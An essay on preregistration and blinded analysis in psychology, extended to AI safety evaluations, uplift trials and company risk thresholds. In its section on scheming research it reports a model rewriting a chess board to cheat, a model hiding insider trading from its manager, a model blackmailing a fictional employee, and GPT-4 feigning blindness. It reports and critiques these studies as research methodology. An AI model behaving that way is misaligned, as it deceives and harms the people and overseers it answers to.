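Researchers could remove the problem of self-selection by assigning studies to a format at random. *The Registered Revisions Project*, run by the Center for Open Science, does this for a related policy, in which a journal commits to a paper before seeing the results of extra work that reviewers request. Each participating journal runs its own randomised trial under a shared protocol, and the Center is still recruiting journals. Because authors do not choose their group, the trials should separate the effect of the journal's commitment from differences between authors who would seek it and those who would not. They cannot show the effect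 of making that commitment before a study begins, because authors have already analysed their main data by the time reviewers request revisions.

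## Whether a plan made in advance adds to the evidence

Suppose two psychologists, Ruth and Tom, download the same survey of 200 people to test whether naps improve memory. Both exclude anyone who napped for less than ten minutes, run the same test, and get a p-value of 0.03. The only difference is that Ruth registered this exact analysis before the organisers released the data, and Tom registered nothing. Is Ruth's evidence stronger than Tom's?

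Supporters of preregistration usually say that a plan made in advance adds to the evidence, even though the numbers are the same without it, because a result supports a hypothesis only if it would have been unlikely had the hypothesis been false. In 1866 the logician John Venn described a man who showed people a target on a barn door with a bullet hole through its centre. The man had fired the shot from a hundred yards away, but he had drawn the target afterwards. The hole would have been in the centre however badly he aimed, so it was no evidence of his skill.

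Tom may have done something similar without noticing. If his p-value had been 0.08, he might have switched to a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in one direction only and would have given him 0.04. A researcher who is always ready to switch can have a false-positive rate of up to 10% instead of 5%. Tom did not need to switch, but his rate is 5% only if he would not have switched had the data been different. Nobody can calculate the combined effect of all such choices, because even Tom does not know what he would have done with different data. Ruth's plan settled the choices beforehand, or at least lets readers notice if she departed from it.

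With power of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.05, Ruth's significant result multiplies the odds that naps work by 0.8/0.05, or 16. A reader might think that half of all researchers in Tom's position would have stuck to one test, and that the other half would have tried alternatives, which gives them 90% power but a false-positive rate of 30%. Tom may well have stuck to one test, but the reader cannot tell, so his result multiplies the odds by only 0.85/0.175, or about 4.9.

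### Results that did not happen

Many Bayesian statisticians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief and update them as data arrive, reject the starting point of this argument. They hold that the evidence in a set of data depends only on how probable those data are under each hypothesis (the likelihood principle), so results that might have occurred but did not are irrelevant.

For example, someone tosses a coin and gets nine heads and three tails. If she had planned to toss it 12 times, the chance that a fair coin would give at least nine heads is 7.3%. If she had planned to toss it until the third tail, the chance that a fair coin would take at least 12 tosses is 3.3%. The p-value depends on her plan, although the tosses are the same. In a Bayesian comparison, these tosses are 4.8 times as probable from a coin that lands heads 75% of the time as from a fair one, whichever plan she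 had. By the same reasoning, the tests Tom might have run have no bearing on the one he did run.

The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers is a Bayesian but supports preregistration. In *A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant, at Best”*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, he concedes that a Bayesian robot with perfectly unbiased data would not need it, because the robot would have assigned a probability to every possible hypothesis before the data arrived and would then update them all. He argues that people cannot do this, and that once they have seen the data they cannot help judging a hypothesis that fits them to be more plausible than they would have beforehand.

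The figure of 4.8 compares a fair coin with one that lands heads 75% of the time, which is exactly the share of heads in the data. Someone who chose that alternative after seeing the tosses would have picked the one that gives the highest figure. If she had thought beforehand that every possible bias was equally likely, the tosses would favour a biased coin over a fair one by only 1.4 to 1. A Bayesian therefore also needs to know what the researcher believed before seeing the data, and a dated plan is one way to record it.

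Wagenmakers adds that Bayesians usually have to update on other people's reports, which may leave out participants, conditions or whole studies. If Tom ran 20 independent tests and published the best one, the reader has learned that at least one of 20 tests was significant, which is more likely than not even when there is no effect. The likelihood principle doesn't justify ignoring this selection, because it applies to the complete data, which the reader does not have.

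### Theory instead of timing

Wagenmakers was answering a preprint by Aba Szollosi and six colleagues, who argue that a result's value depends on the theory behind it, not on when anyone wrote that theory down. They give the example of a random guess that correctly predicts an experiment's outcome. Nobody would rely on the guess to predict the next experiment, and registering it would not make it more reliable. They also see nothing wrong with an explanation thought of after the experiment, as long as it survives equally rigorous tests.

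Wagenmakers agrees with much of this. He thinks it does not matter whether the theory or the data came first, as long as the data did not shape the theory. Astronomers knew about a drift in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's general relativity explained it. The drift still counts as strong support for the theory, because Einstein apparently did not use it to construct the theory.

The disagreement is over how far a theory determines the analysis. Szollosi and colleagues say that corrections for multiple tests become irrelevant when theory determines which comparisons to make. Wagenmakers challenges them to name one psychological theory that determines its analysis so completely that it leaves no alternative, and says he does not believe anyone can. He seems to be right, since no theory of memory specifies that a nap must last ten minutes rather than fifteen, and Tom could defend either.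 Astrophysicists have far more precise theories than psychologists do, and they still blind their analyses.

Mark Rubin, another critic, argues that readers can recognise a weak rationale even if they are misled about when the researcher thought of it. That is a fair point about hypotheses, which readers can judge on their merits, but it is less helpful with choices that a paper doesn't report. Readers of the Beatles experiment, for example, had no way to discover the third song.

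Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021), in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, dispute a broader claim, that using the same data more than once invalidates any statistical inference. They argue that such rules need mathematical proof, and that preregistration is neither necessary nor sufficient for controlling false positives. Devezer is also one of the two critics whose work led to the retraction of the paper on replicability.

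They are right that researchers can reuse data safely if they account for it. A team that checks its results halfway through a study and again at the end can keep its overall false-positive rate at 5% by using a p-value threshold of about 0.029 both times. Someone who picks the best of 20 independent tests can do the same by requiring a p-value below about 0.0026. But both corrections require the researcher to know the rule she used to choose. Tom has no rule because he would have reacted to whatever he saw, so he cannot say whether to correct for two analyses or for 50. Preregistration is an easy way to know the rule, though not the only one.

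The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives examples in which choosing a hypothesis to fit the data does no harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes one in which someone averages a class's exam scores and then proposes that number as the class average. The hypothesis comes from the data, but it could hardly have passed the test if it were false. Another example is the 1919 eclipse test of Einstein's prediction that the Sun bends starlight. Astronomers discarded one set of photographs that conflicted with this prediction, on the grounds that the Sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo considers this legitimate because the evidence of damage was good, although at least one later author questions whether it was.

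Mayo calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it. The exam average and a well-supported decision to discard bad photographs both pass severe tests, but a correlation picked out of hundreds does not. One study compared many features of infant care, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting, so some strong correlations were almost certain to appear by chance.

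The psychologist Daniël Lakens defends preregistration on these grounds, arguing that a plan lets other researchers see how severe a test was. A plan does not make the hypothesis true, and an unregistered test can be just as severe. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* adds that a plan is worth more the more specific its claim, for example a range for the size of the effect. Ruth's prediction would have been easier to prove wrong if she had said that nappers would remember between two and four extra words.

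### Predicting and fitting

Philosophers argued about cases like Ruth and Tom's long before preregistration existed. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell thought a theory that correctly predicted something surprising must be true, while John Stuart Mill thought such predictions impressed only the ignorant. In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He explained that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it. That reason supports the hypothesis, and the timing adds nothing, even for a lucky guess.

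Patrick Maher's thought experiment shows why the opposite view is attractive. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results in advance, ending with heads, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Almost everyone would bet on the second person's last prediction. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about one in $6 \times 10^{29}$, so the second person almost certainly has some way of knowing the results.

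In Marc Lange's version of the example, the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads, and it hardly matters who predicted them, because anyone can see the pattern. Knowing when a hypothesis was made helps when observers cannot see for themselves whether it describes a real pattern or is a list of facts put together afterwards. The same probably holds for data analysis. If there were only one sensible way to test whether naps improve memory, Ruth's plan would add little.

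Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explain how fitting a theory to data can go wrong. All measurements contain noise, and a sufficiently flexible theory can overfit, matching the noise so closely that it predicts new data badly. They suggest that building a theory around known data is a poor method only when the researcher fails to guard against overfitting.

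They imagine two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator, who end up with the same data. Penny formed her theory from the first part and correctly predicted the rest, while Annie saw everything before she began. If both theories are available for inspection, a reader can compare them with a standard score:

$$\text{score} = \log P(\text{data} \mid \text{best-fitting version of the theory}) - k$$

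Here $k$ is the number of quantities the scientist could adjust to improve the fit. Suppose Penny's theory has three adjustable quantities and a log-probability of −50, and Annie's has eight and −46. Annie's fits the data better, but Penny's score is −53 and Annie's is −54, so Penny's theory should predict slightly better. The reader can learn this from the theories themselves, so knowing who predicted what adds nothing. But if the reader knows only that both theories fit well, Penny's successful prediction is evidence that she did not overfit, and the reader has no such evidence about Annie.

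Readers of a psychology article are usually in the second situation. Tom's article describes a simple comparison of two groups, which appears to have a small $k$. But he may also have adjusted the minimum length of a nap, the measure of memory and the rule for excluding people, and the formula includes none of these adjustments. Ruth's plan is evidence that she did not make such adjustments. Philosophers call this position weak predictivism. It holds that prediction is valuable as a sign of something else, in this case that nobody tuned the analysis to the result. A reader who knew every choice Tom made, and every choice he would have made with different data, would have no reason to prefer Ruth's result to his.

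This also explains why it is wrong to lie about timing. *State of the field*, a 2013 review of the debate, describes a scientist who already has the data and pretends to have predicted them. Her data are genuine, yet people feel that she has undermined her results. A natural explanation is that she has overstated the support for her theory. The editors who retracted the replicability paper reacted similarly to its mistaken claim of preregistration.

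Prediction has a drawback too. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out that a scientist who has announced a prediction has a motive to make the data fit it, while one who builds a theory around existing data can change the theory. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which supposedly made electric sparks slightly brighter. More than 40 French scientists reported seeing this effect, though it does not exist. Dellsén concludes that, other things being equal, we should trust data more if the theory came after them.

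This does not affect Ruth and Tom, since neither collected the data. It could affect a psychologist who tests her own participants, because having made a public prediction gives her one more reason to want it to come true. But a researcher who hasn't preregistered usually hopes for a particular result too, so the difference is probably small. It should be smaller still in a Registered Report, where the journal will publish whatever the result.

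### Plans that settle too little or too much

All this assumes that the plan restricts the researcher, and many plans are too vague to do so. In the simulations by Simmons and colleagues, the freedom to choose whether to control for gender by itself more than doubled the false-positive rate. A study whose plan left only that choice open would have a much lower false-positive rate than one that used all four kinds of flexibility they simulated, but the rate would still exceed the 5% that readers assume.

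Researchers also depart from specific plans, often without saying so, but preregistration still lets readers detect these changes in principle. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, could find undisclosed changes only because they could compare the articles with the preregistered plans.

A good plan may also turn out to be wrong. Suppose Ruth finds that three people reported napping for 40 hours a day. Dropping them would clearly improve her analysis, but her plan did not mention impossible answers, and she may already know that the result is significant only without them. She can follow a plan she knows is bad, or make a sensible change and lose the protection the plan gave her.

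Szollosi and colleagues also doubt that writing a plan helps researchers think better, since it does not teach them how to improve a theory. Researchers are more positive. *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow* sums up their experience as better science but more work, and reports that the benefit depends on how thorough the plan is. Wagenmakers regards any such benefit as a side effect, and thinks that preventing bias is reason enough to preregister. Physicists had already found another way to solve Ruth's problem with the 40-hour naps.

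### Shuffling the outcome

In 2015 Robert MacCoun and Saul Perlmutter, an astrophysicist whose Supernova Cosmology Project had published a blind analysis in 2006, proposed in *Nature* that other sciences, including psychology, should adopt the method. Gilles Dutilh, Alexandra Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers then worked out how psychologists could do it. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair*, they complain that preregistration treats searching for significant results and responding reasonably to odd data as the same offence. Blinding prevents the search but still lets researchers adjust their analysis when the data are odd.

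The method needs two people, a data manager who alters the data and an analyst who sees only the altered version. In one example, a study records an IQ estimate and a mathematics score for students from different schools. The manager shuffles the mathematics scores among the students and changes nothing else. The analyst can still check for missing scores, impossible scores and large numbers of full marks. She can also see how IQ varies between schools, which affects her choice of model. But any relationship between IQ and mathematics scores is now accidental. With 300 students, the shuffled correlation would typically be within about 0.06 of zero, whatever the real one was.

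Once the analyst has settled on her analysis, the manager gives her the real data and she runs the analysis unchanged. Ruth could have dropped the 40-hour naps at the blind stage without knowing whether that would help her.

Shuffling only the outcome lets the analyst see how IQ and the other predictors are related. But the shuffle destroys the shape of the relationship between IQ and mathematics scores along with its strength, so she cannot see whether scores rise steadily with IQ or level off. She might need to know this, so she would have to plan for it, for example by writing down in advance what she will do if the relationship is curved. KTeV's physicists had a similar problem when they removed their secret sign early.

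Psychologists can also use blinding before they register an analysis. *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* recommends that researchers working with existing data try out their analysis on a scrambled copy, register the analysis, and only then run it on the real data. Ideally an independent "data guardian" does the scrambling, so that the researcher doesn't have the original while planning the analysis. This would suit Ruth and Tom, whose survey already exists, better than it would suit a psychologist who has watched her own data come in.

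Other researchers have registered first and blinded afterwards. *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule* tested an explanation of why people's slowest responses are especially informative about their intelligence. A journal accepted the plan in October 2015, and the analyst then prepared the analysis on blinded data. He found and corrected an inconsistency in the plan. The authors still count the analysis as confirmatory because he could not see the results.

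After the blind came off, they found and corrected a typing error in the code that labelled the stimuli. They argue that only one correction was possible, which is plausible, but readers have to trust their judgement. The earlier correction doesn't require that trust, because they made it while the data were still blinded. *Are Semantic Representations Stable?*, a study of how people understand phrases such as "most" and "more than half", also adjusted its registered analysis on blinded data, and the researchers uploaded the final version before running it on the real data.

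Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen (2025), in *Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster a Productive Collaboration*, suggest blinding for disputes between the original researchers and the people who try to replicate their study. The two sides often disagree about whether the replication used the right analysis. If they agree on an analysis while the outcome is hidden, neither can object to it later merely because of its result.

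### A trial with 120 teams

Psychologists have directly compared blinding with preregistration, but physicists have not done the same for blind and open analysis. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Many-Analysts Approach to the Relation Between Religiosity and Well-being* describes a project that asked 120 teams to analyse data on 10,535 people from 24 countries. The teams examined whether religious people report higher well-being, and whether this depends on how normal it is to be religious in their country. The organisers had 61 teams preregister their analysis and 59 develop theirs on a blinded version of the data. Every team had to submit its plan before it received the real data.

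In *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project*, Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and Wagenmakers measure the evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the results are under one hypothesis than under another.

| | Preregistration | Blinding |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 61 | 59 |
| Estimated chance of departing from the plan | 38% | 20% |
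| Teams that changed their exclusion rules | 10 | 1 |
| Teams that changed how they measured religiosity or cultural norms | 8 | 1 |

The Bayes factor for fewer departures under blinding was 71, which is strong evidence of a difference. The size of the difference is less certain, because with about 60 teams in each group, the gap of 18 percentage points has a standard error of roughly 8. The true gap could be anywhere from very small to about 33 points. The teams that preregistered mostly departed from their plans on choices they could have got right by looking at the data, such as whom to exclude.

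The researchers had expected blinding to take less time than preregistration, but found a Bayes factor of 13 in favour of the two taking about equally long. Teams spent a median of eight hours planning the analysis and another eight carrying it out. The researchers found no evidence that blinding felt like less effort, and moderate evidence that it was less frustrating. Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers, who had helped to propose the method, deserve credit for reporting the failed prediction.

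The teams reported their own departures from their plans. Fewer departures do not necessarily mean less bias, because a team that changes its exclusion rule after seeing the real data may be correcting an oversight. The experiment shows that blinding gives teams fewer occasions to make such changes, and so fewer occasions to make a biased choice.

The organisers looked for bias in the answers and found that teams that thought the hypotheses more plausible beforehand did not report larger effects. The correlations were −0.21 for the question about well-being and 0.01 for the one about cultural norms. Borjas and Breznau, by contrast, reported bias among teams studying immigration. However, both groups in the religion project had a safeguard, and without a group free to analyse the data as it liked, nobody can tell whether the safeguards prevented bias or there was none to prevent.

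The teams' answers also show that a result can depend on which honest plan a researcher chooses. All 99 teams whose results the organisers could put on a common scale found that religious people report higher well-being, with intervals that excluded zero. The effect of cultural norms was much smaller, and only 66 of 101 teams had an interval that excluded zero. If Ruth had registered one of those 101 analyses, her plan would have protected her from choosing it for its result, but another careful person's plan might have led to the opposite conclusion. Readers need the results of many defensible analyses side by side to see this. One way to provide them is a specification curve, which displays the result of every defensible combination of choices.

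## Preregistration of AI safety evaluations

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Companies and governments use the results when they judge whether a model is safe enough to release. Researchers who run safety evaluations have at least as many choices to make as Ruth and Tom did, but few of them register a plan first. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

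### Who runs the tests

AI companies produce much of the evidence about their own models. Before a release, a company may test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, and publish the results in a system card or model report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) describes such tests as a key part of the companies' voluntary safety policies. Some companies also publish broader assessments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through harmful actions of their own was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

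Outside evaluators such as METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute also run tests. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The assessment covered AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) that the companies use internally. Academics like Gringras mostly test models through the online services that the companies sell.

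Companies gain from reassuring results. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues list ways a developer could make its model look better. It could report only the benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on which the model did well, compare it only with weaker models, or choose the most favourable scoring method. They also say that system cards give very little information about why the company chose its tests or whether it ran others that it didn't report.

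Researchers who worry about AI may have the opposite bias. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) points out that most AI safety researchers are concerned about the technology, which may lead them to over-interpret signs of it going wrong. It adds that a small, close-knit group wrote most of the alarming papers, and that the press often reports such papers with fanfare.

Because of these motives, a worried researcher is more likely to report a danger that does not exist, and a company is more likely to miss one that does. The ratio used to weigh a positive finding also applies to a reassuring one. It is the chance of a reassuring result if the model is safe, divided by the chance of one if it is dangerous. If those chances are 95% and 10%, a reassuring result multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 9.5. If flattering choices raise the second chance to 30%, it multiplies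 them by only about 3.

### Chimpanzees and scheming models

Summerfield and colleagues at the AI Security Institute criticise research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace had similar hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim, but when he recorded every exchange and counted the signs, he found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim, much as the people watching Clever Hans had prompted the horse. Nim's famous sixteen-sign "sentence" consisted of repeated requests for an orange.

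Summerfield and colleagues find the same reliance on anecdote in work on scheming. In a widely repeated story, OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat it rarely mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

Many studies also lack a control condition or a stated null hypothesis. In one, researchers counted how often models cheated at chess against a strong program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that this is cheating. But the researchers also counted unexpected moves as possible cheating, and these may simply be bad moves. In another study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. That result is consistent with models simply following instructions.

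The framing of a test can make an ordinary result sound sinister. A model told both to finish a set of maths problems no matter what and to shut itself down will sometimes do one and sometimes the other. Summerfield and colleagues say that a model told to recommend one dessert, and then told that another is better, would also waver, but that nobody would call this a threat to humanity.

One defence of these studies is that many only set out to show that a behaviour is possible. In one, a model running a simulated stock portfolio traded on an insider tip and then hid this from its manager. The researchers wrote that they treated their single example "as an existence proof" and drew no conclusions about how often the behaviour would happen.

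This is a good defence of a modest claim. A single injection can prove that a search program has a fault, and one clear case of deception proves that a model can deceive. But establishing that a case is clear usually requires a control. A single case also doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs. If a model does something strange by accident in 1% of runs, a researcher who runs it 500 times has about a 99% chance of finding an example to publish.

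Summerfield and colleagues do not claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely, and they were judging the studies available in mid-2025. Since then, frequency and severity have become more important questions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges some misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developers intended). It argues that the expected harm from this known misalignment is low, and that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment.

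A registered plan would fix some of these problems. The chess researchers would have had to decide beforehand whether an odd move counts as cheating. In another study, a model blackmailed a fictional employee in a scenario that the study's designers admit ruled out other ways for the model to reach its goal. A plan could have recorded how many earlier versions of the scenario they tried, but it would not have shown whether a model that blackmails someone in a contrived story would do so in a real office. Summerfield and colleagues note that a few researchers in the field have begun to preregister parts of their analysis.

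### Thousands of versions of one experiment

Vaccaro (2026) points out in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that trying another version of an experiment on an AI model takes seconds and costs pennies. A psychologist studying people would have to recruit more of them. Ordinary AI benchmarks are just as cheap to run, but their questions and scoring are fixed. In a behavioural experiment on a model, the researcher chooses the wording of the prompt (the text given to the model), the model and its version, the randomness of its answers, how often to retry when it refuses, and how to turn its replies into numbers.

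Vaccaro shows how much these choices matter with an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. She ran it in 2,430 versions, varying the model family, the instructions, the question, the anchor's distance from a sensible answer, how the anchor was presented and the treatment of outliers. The effects ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could truthfully report that three models from different companies all showed human-like anchoring, which sounds like a careful check, after picking those three results from a set that mostly showed something different.

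Some of this spread is real, since different models may well respond differently to anchors. The 2,430 results therefore do not all estimate one quantity, whereas the 71 teams were all meant to estimate the same effect of immigration. But a paper that makes a claim about "language models" in general hides that variation.

If there were no anchoring, about 120 of the 2,430 versions would still be significant at p < 0.05 by chance, and a five-sigma threshold would remove nearly all of them. A stricter threshold would help less against the effects of small changes in a prompt, which can shift a model's answers consistently. Such a shift acts like the faulty camera, and a researcher can easily do enough runs to push it past five sigma.

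### A preregistered test of six models

Gringras tested whether safety scores measured on a model alone still hold when a company puts the model inside a scaffold, software that passes it a task in steps and combines its answers. He registered his hypotheses, scoring rules and main statistical model on the Open Science Framework before he collected data.

He tested six models, in the versions on sale in February 2026, on 2,617 questions about social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and when to refuse a request. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. One let the model reason in steps and use simple tools, and another had a second copy criticise the first one's answer. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into parts for separate copies to answer and then combined the results. After exclusions, he had 60,112 scored responses.

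The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% with tools, 75.0% with a critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. The small drops with tools and a critic were statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so many responses. But Gringras had registered in advance that he would treat rates within two percentage points of each other as practically equivalent, which kept him from concluding that all scaffolds make models less safe. The 7.3-point drop with map-reduce was well outside that margin.

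Before scoring, a program removed anything that would identify the model or scaffold. A fixed rule scored the 81% of responses that were multiple-choice, and another AI model judged the rest. Removing the identifying details protected the scoring from favouritism. KTeV's hidden constant covered more of the analysis, protecting nearly every choice the physicists made until they revealed the answer.

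Gringras's preregistered plan mattered most for the scoring rule. Some evaluators detect refusals with a program that looks for typical phrases, which can mistake long, step-by-step reasoning for partial compliance. Gringras found that this method would have created, reversed or overstated four of his five exploratory findings. He had registered an AI judge as his main method, so readers can tell that he did not choose it for its results. In his log of departures from the plan, he writes that he "now" uses that judge as registered, which suggests that an earlier version did not, a discrepancy nobody could have noticed without the plan.

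He also listed 29 researcher degrees of freedom in advance. He had planned a specification curve of 1,000 to 2,000 analyses, but ran a main one of 18 and an exploratory one of 384. All 18 main specifications showed that map-reduce lowers measured safety. In the main analysis, the critic made models slightly less safe, but in 74% of the specifications in the exploratory curve it made them significantly safer. Registering one defensible analysis did not settle the critic's effect, just as it would not have settled the effect of cultural norms in the religion project.

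The 500 questions that Gringras had registered as a test of sycophancy turned out to be factual ones, such as whether the model uses a particular technical mechanism, and no scoring rule could fix that mistake. He kept them as a comparison with no safety content and added real sycophancy questions in an addendum, after he had begun collecting data. A reviewer of a Registered Report might have caught the mistake by reading a few of the questions, but an online registry records the date of a plan without checking whether the plan makes sense.

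The study departed from its registration in other ways. A configuration error halved the maximum length of answers through scaffolds, and he replaced the registered statistical model. A second registered experiment was supposed to use new questions but reused 600 from the first, so he reports its results only as descriptive. He discloses all of these departures, unlike most of the psychologists in the sample that Claesen and colleagues examined.

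Much of the apparent loss of safety under map-reduce came from changing the question. When the scaffold split up a multiple-choice question, the copies of the model that worked on the parts almost never saw the answer options. Putting the options back recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, but none of it for a fifth, Meta's Llama 4.

Gringras followed this up with 220 questions asked in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. He fixed the design before collecting the data but did not register it, and he labels the results exploratory. For sycophancy, the shares of answers that resisted the user's opinion were as follows:

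| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 57% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 42% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32% | 49% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22% | 54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 15% | 29% |

Depending on the test format, OpenAI could truthfully report that its model beat Anthropic's by 15 points, or Anthropic could truthfully report the reverse by the same margin. Part of the difference between these results may come from the scoring, because a rule scored one format and an AI judge scored the other. Gringras concludes that nobody should decide whether to release a model based on a single overall safety score.

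He also had a conflict of interest that preregistration could not remove, because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote most of his testing software and was one of the models under test. When he left that model out of the analysis, the drop under map-reduce shrank from 7.3 points to 5.6, and the two small effects were no longer significant. He has released his code and asks an independent team to repeat the study with software built by a different model.

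### What a plan should contain

Carro and colleagues propose a general procedure, PREP-Eval, with six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. Evaluators register everything up to the project plan before they collect data, and at the end they file a report that explains every departure from what they registered. They can make the registration public or share it only with an outside body. Carro and colleagues also note that the UK AI Security Institute said in 2024 that it preregisters evaluations to speed up its work while maintaining quality.

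The fifth phase of PREP-Eval has a weak point. Evaluators begin it with a preliminary look at the data and may adjust their analysis plan if they see something unexpected. A team that can see its results could steer the analysis then, even if it reports the change. Evaluators could do this step on scrambled data instead, as the blinded teams in the religion project did.

Vaccaro's template is more specific. Researchers record the exact version of each model, the full text of every prompt, the rules for handling refusals and the scoring method. They also disclose their pilot tests, including how many prompts they tried and which models they tested. Researchers can legitimately try fifteen prompts before registering one, but they may have chosen that one because it gave the expected answer.

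Disclosing pilots matters more with AI models than with people. A psychologist who runs a pilot and then registers the same design has to recruit new participants, so a fluke in the pilot will probably disappear. A model set to give its most likely answer will give nearly the same answer to the same question each time, so a researcher can run the experiment, register it and then "confirm" the result by repeating it. Only new questions or new models would make the second run an independent test.

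STREAM, a standard by McCaslin and colleagues, sets out what companies should disclose about tests of chemical and biological knowledge. One criterion is that a model report should state which results would have changed the company's conclusion. For full marks, the report must also state whether the company registered this beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. Read literally, this requirement could be met by a company admitting that it registered nothing. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM grades the reporting and not the tests themselves.

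Publishers put little pressure on AI researchers to preregister studies. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, report that AI research venues do not require preregistration, and that workshops on it at the major conference NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021 attracted few submissions. Some years ago Gundersen checked the twenty leading AI journals and found that none accepted Registered Reports. He thinks the format suits conferences poorly, because they usually have one deadline and one round of review, and a Registered Report needs two rounds.

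### Trials with novices

Companies and governments also want to know whether AI helps untrained people do dangerous work. Researchers can test this with an uplift trial, in which they randomly give some participants an AI model and others only ordinary tools such as a search engine, and compare how well the groups do on a harmless substitute for the dangerous task. Uplift trials resemble drug trials, so preregistration would suit them well.

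Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, reviewed existing trials, including ones by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found undersized samples and missing control conditions. They measure uplift by dividing the performance of people with AI by that of people without it. They also recommend a third condition, in which the AI does the task alone, to show whether people improve on the model's answer or merely copy it.

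Small trials are more likely to give a reassuring result. Suppose 5% of novices can do a task unaided and 25% can do it with AI, a fivefold uplift. A trial with ten people in each group would find a significant difference only about one time in twenty, and a company could then truthfully report "no significant uplift". The company would need about 80 people in each group to have a 95% chance of finding the difference, which is the level of power Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. They also advise less strict corrections for multiple tests. Such corrections limit false discoveries in psychology, but in these trials they could hide a real danger.

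A useful plan for an uplift trial would fix the sample size, the smallest uplift that would cause concern, and the result that would count as reassuring. Without a definition of a reassuring result, readers can mistake a failure to find a difference for evidence that there is none. Because a published plan could reveal sensitive details, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes run a secure registry for such plans, with independent experts reviewing the methods before the trial begins.

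### Thresholds set in advance

Several companies have committed to safety frameworks, which are policies for what they will do if a model becomes capable of something dangerous. A typical rule requires the company to add specified safeguards before releasing a model that reaches a certain level of skill with biological weapons. Such a rule resembles preregistration because the company commits in advance to how it will act on a result.

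Preregistration restrains a company more when the threshold is precise. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a company tells the UK and US institutes before testing that it will raise its risk level if any three of five listed results occur. The list includes a 30-point improvement by novices and scores above the average expert on at least two benchmarks. If the threshold is only that a model "significantly helps" someone make a weapon, the company can decide afterwards whether the evidence meets it.

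A threshold also relies on assumptions about the tests. Testers assume, for example, that a model that fails the substitute tasks would also fail the dangerous one, and that they have drawn out everything the model can do. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should make companies state and justify these assumptions. They think some of the assumptions cannot yet be justified for AI systems acting on their own, and they want development to stop if the justification is inadequate. Even a company that disagrees with that penalty could register its assumptions along with the threshold.

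Companies can rewrite their own thresholds. Anthropic's August 2026 report lists changes to its framework since the previous report, including new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. A change need not be self-serving, since a company may be tightening a threshold or correcting bad wording, but its timing matters. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. When a threshold changes and the evidence is this close to it, the company should publish its conclusion under both the old and the new wording, as the Irvine gravity group published both its blind result and its improved one.

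### Reviewers who arrive after the result

METR reviewed another part of the same report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

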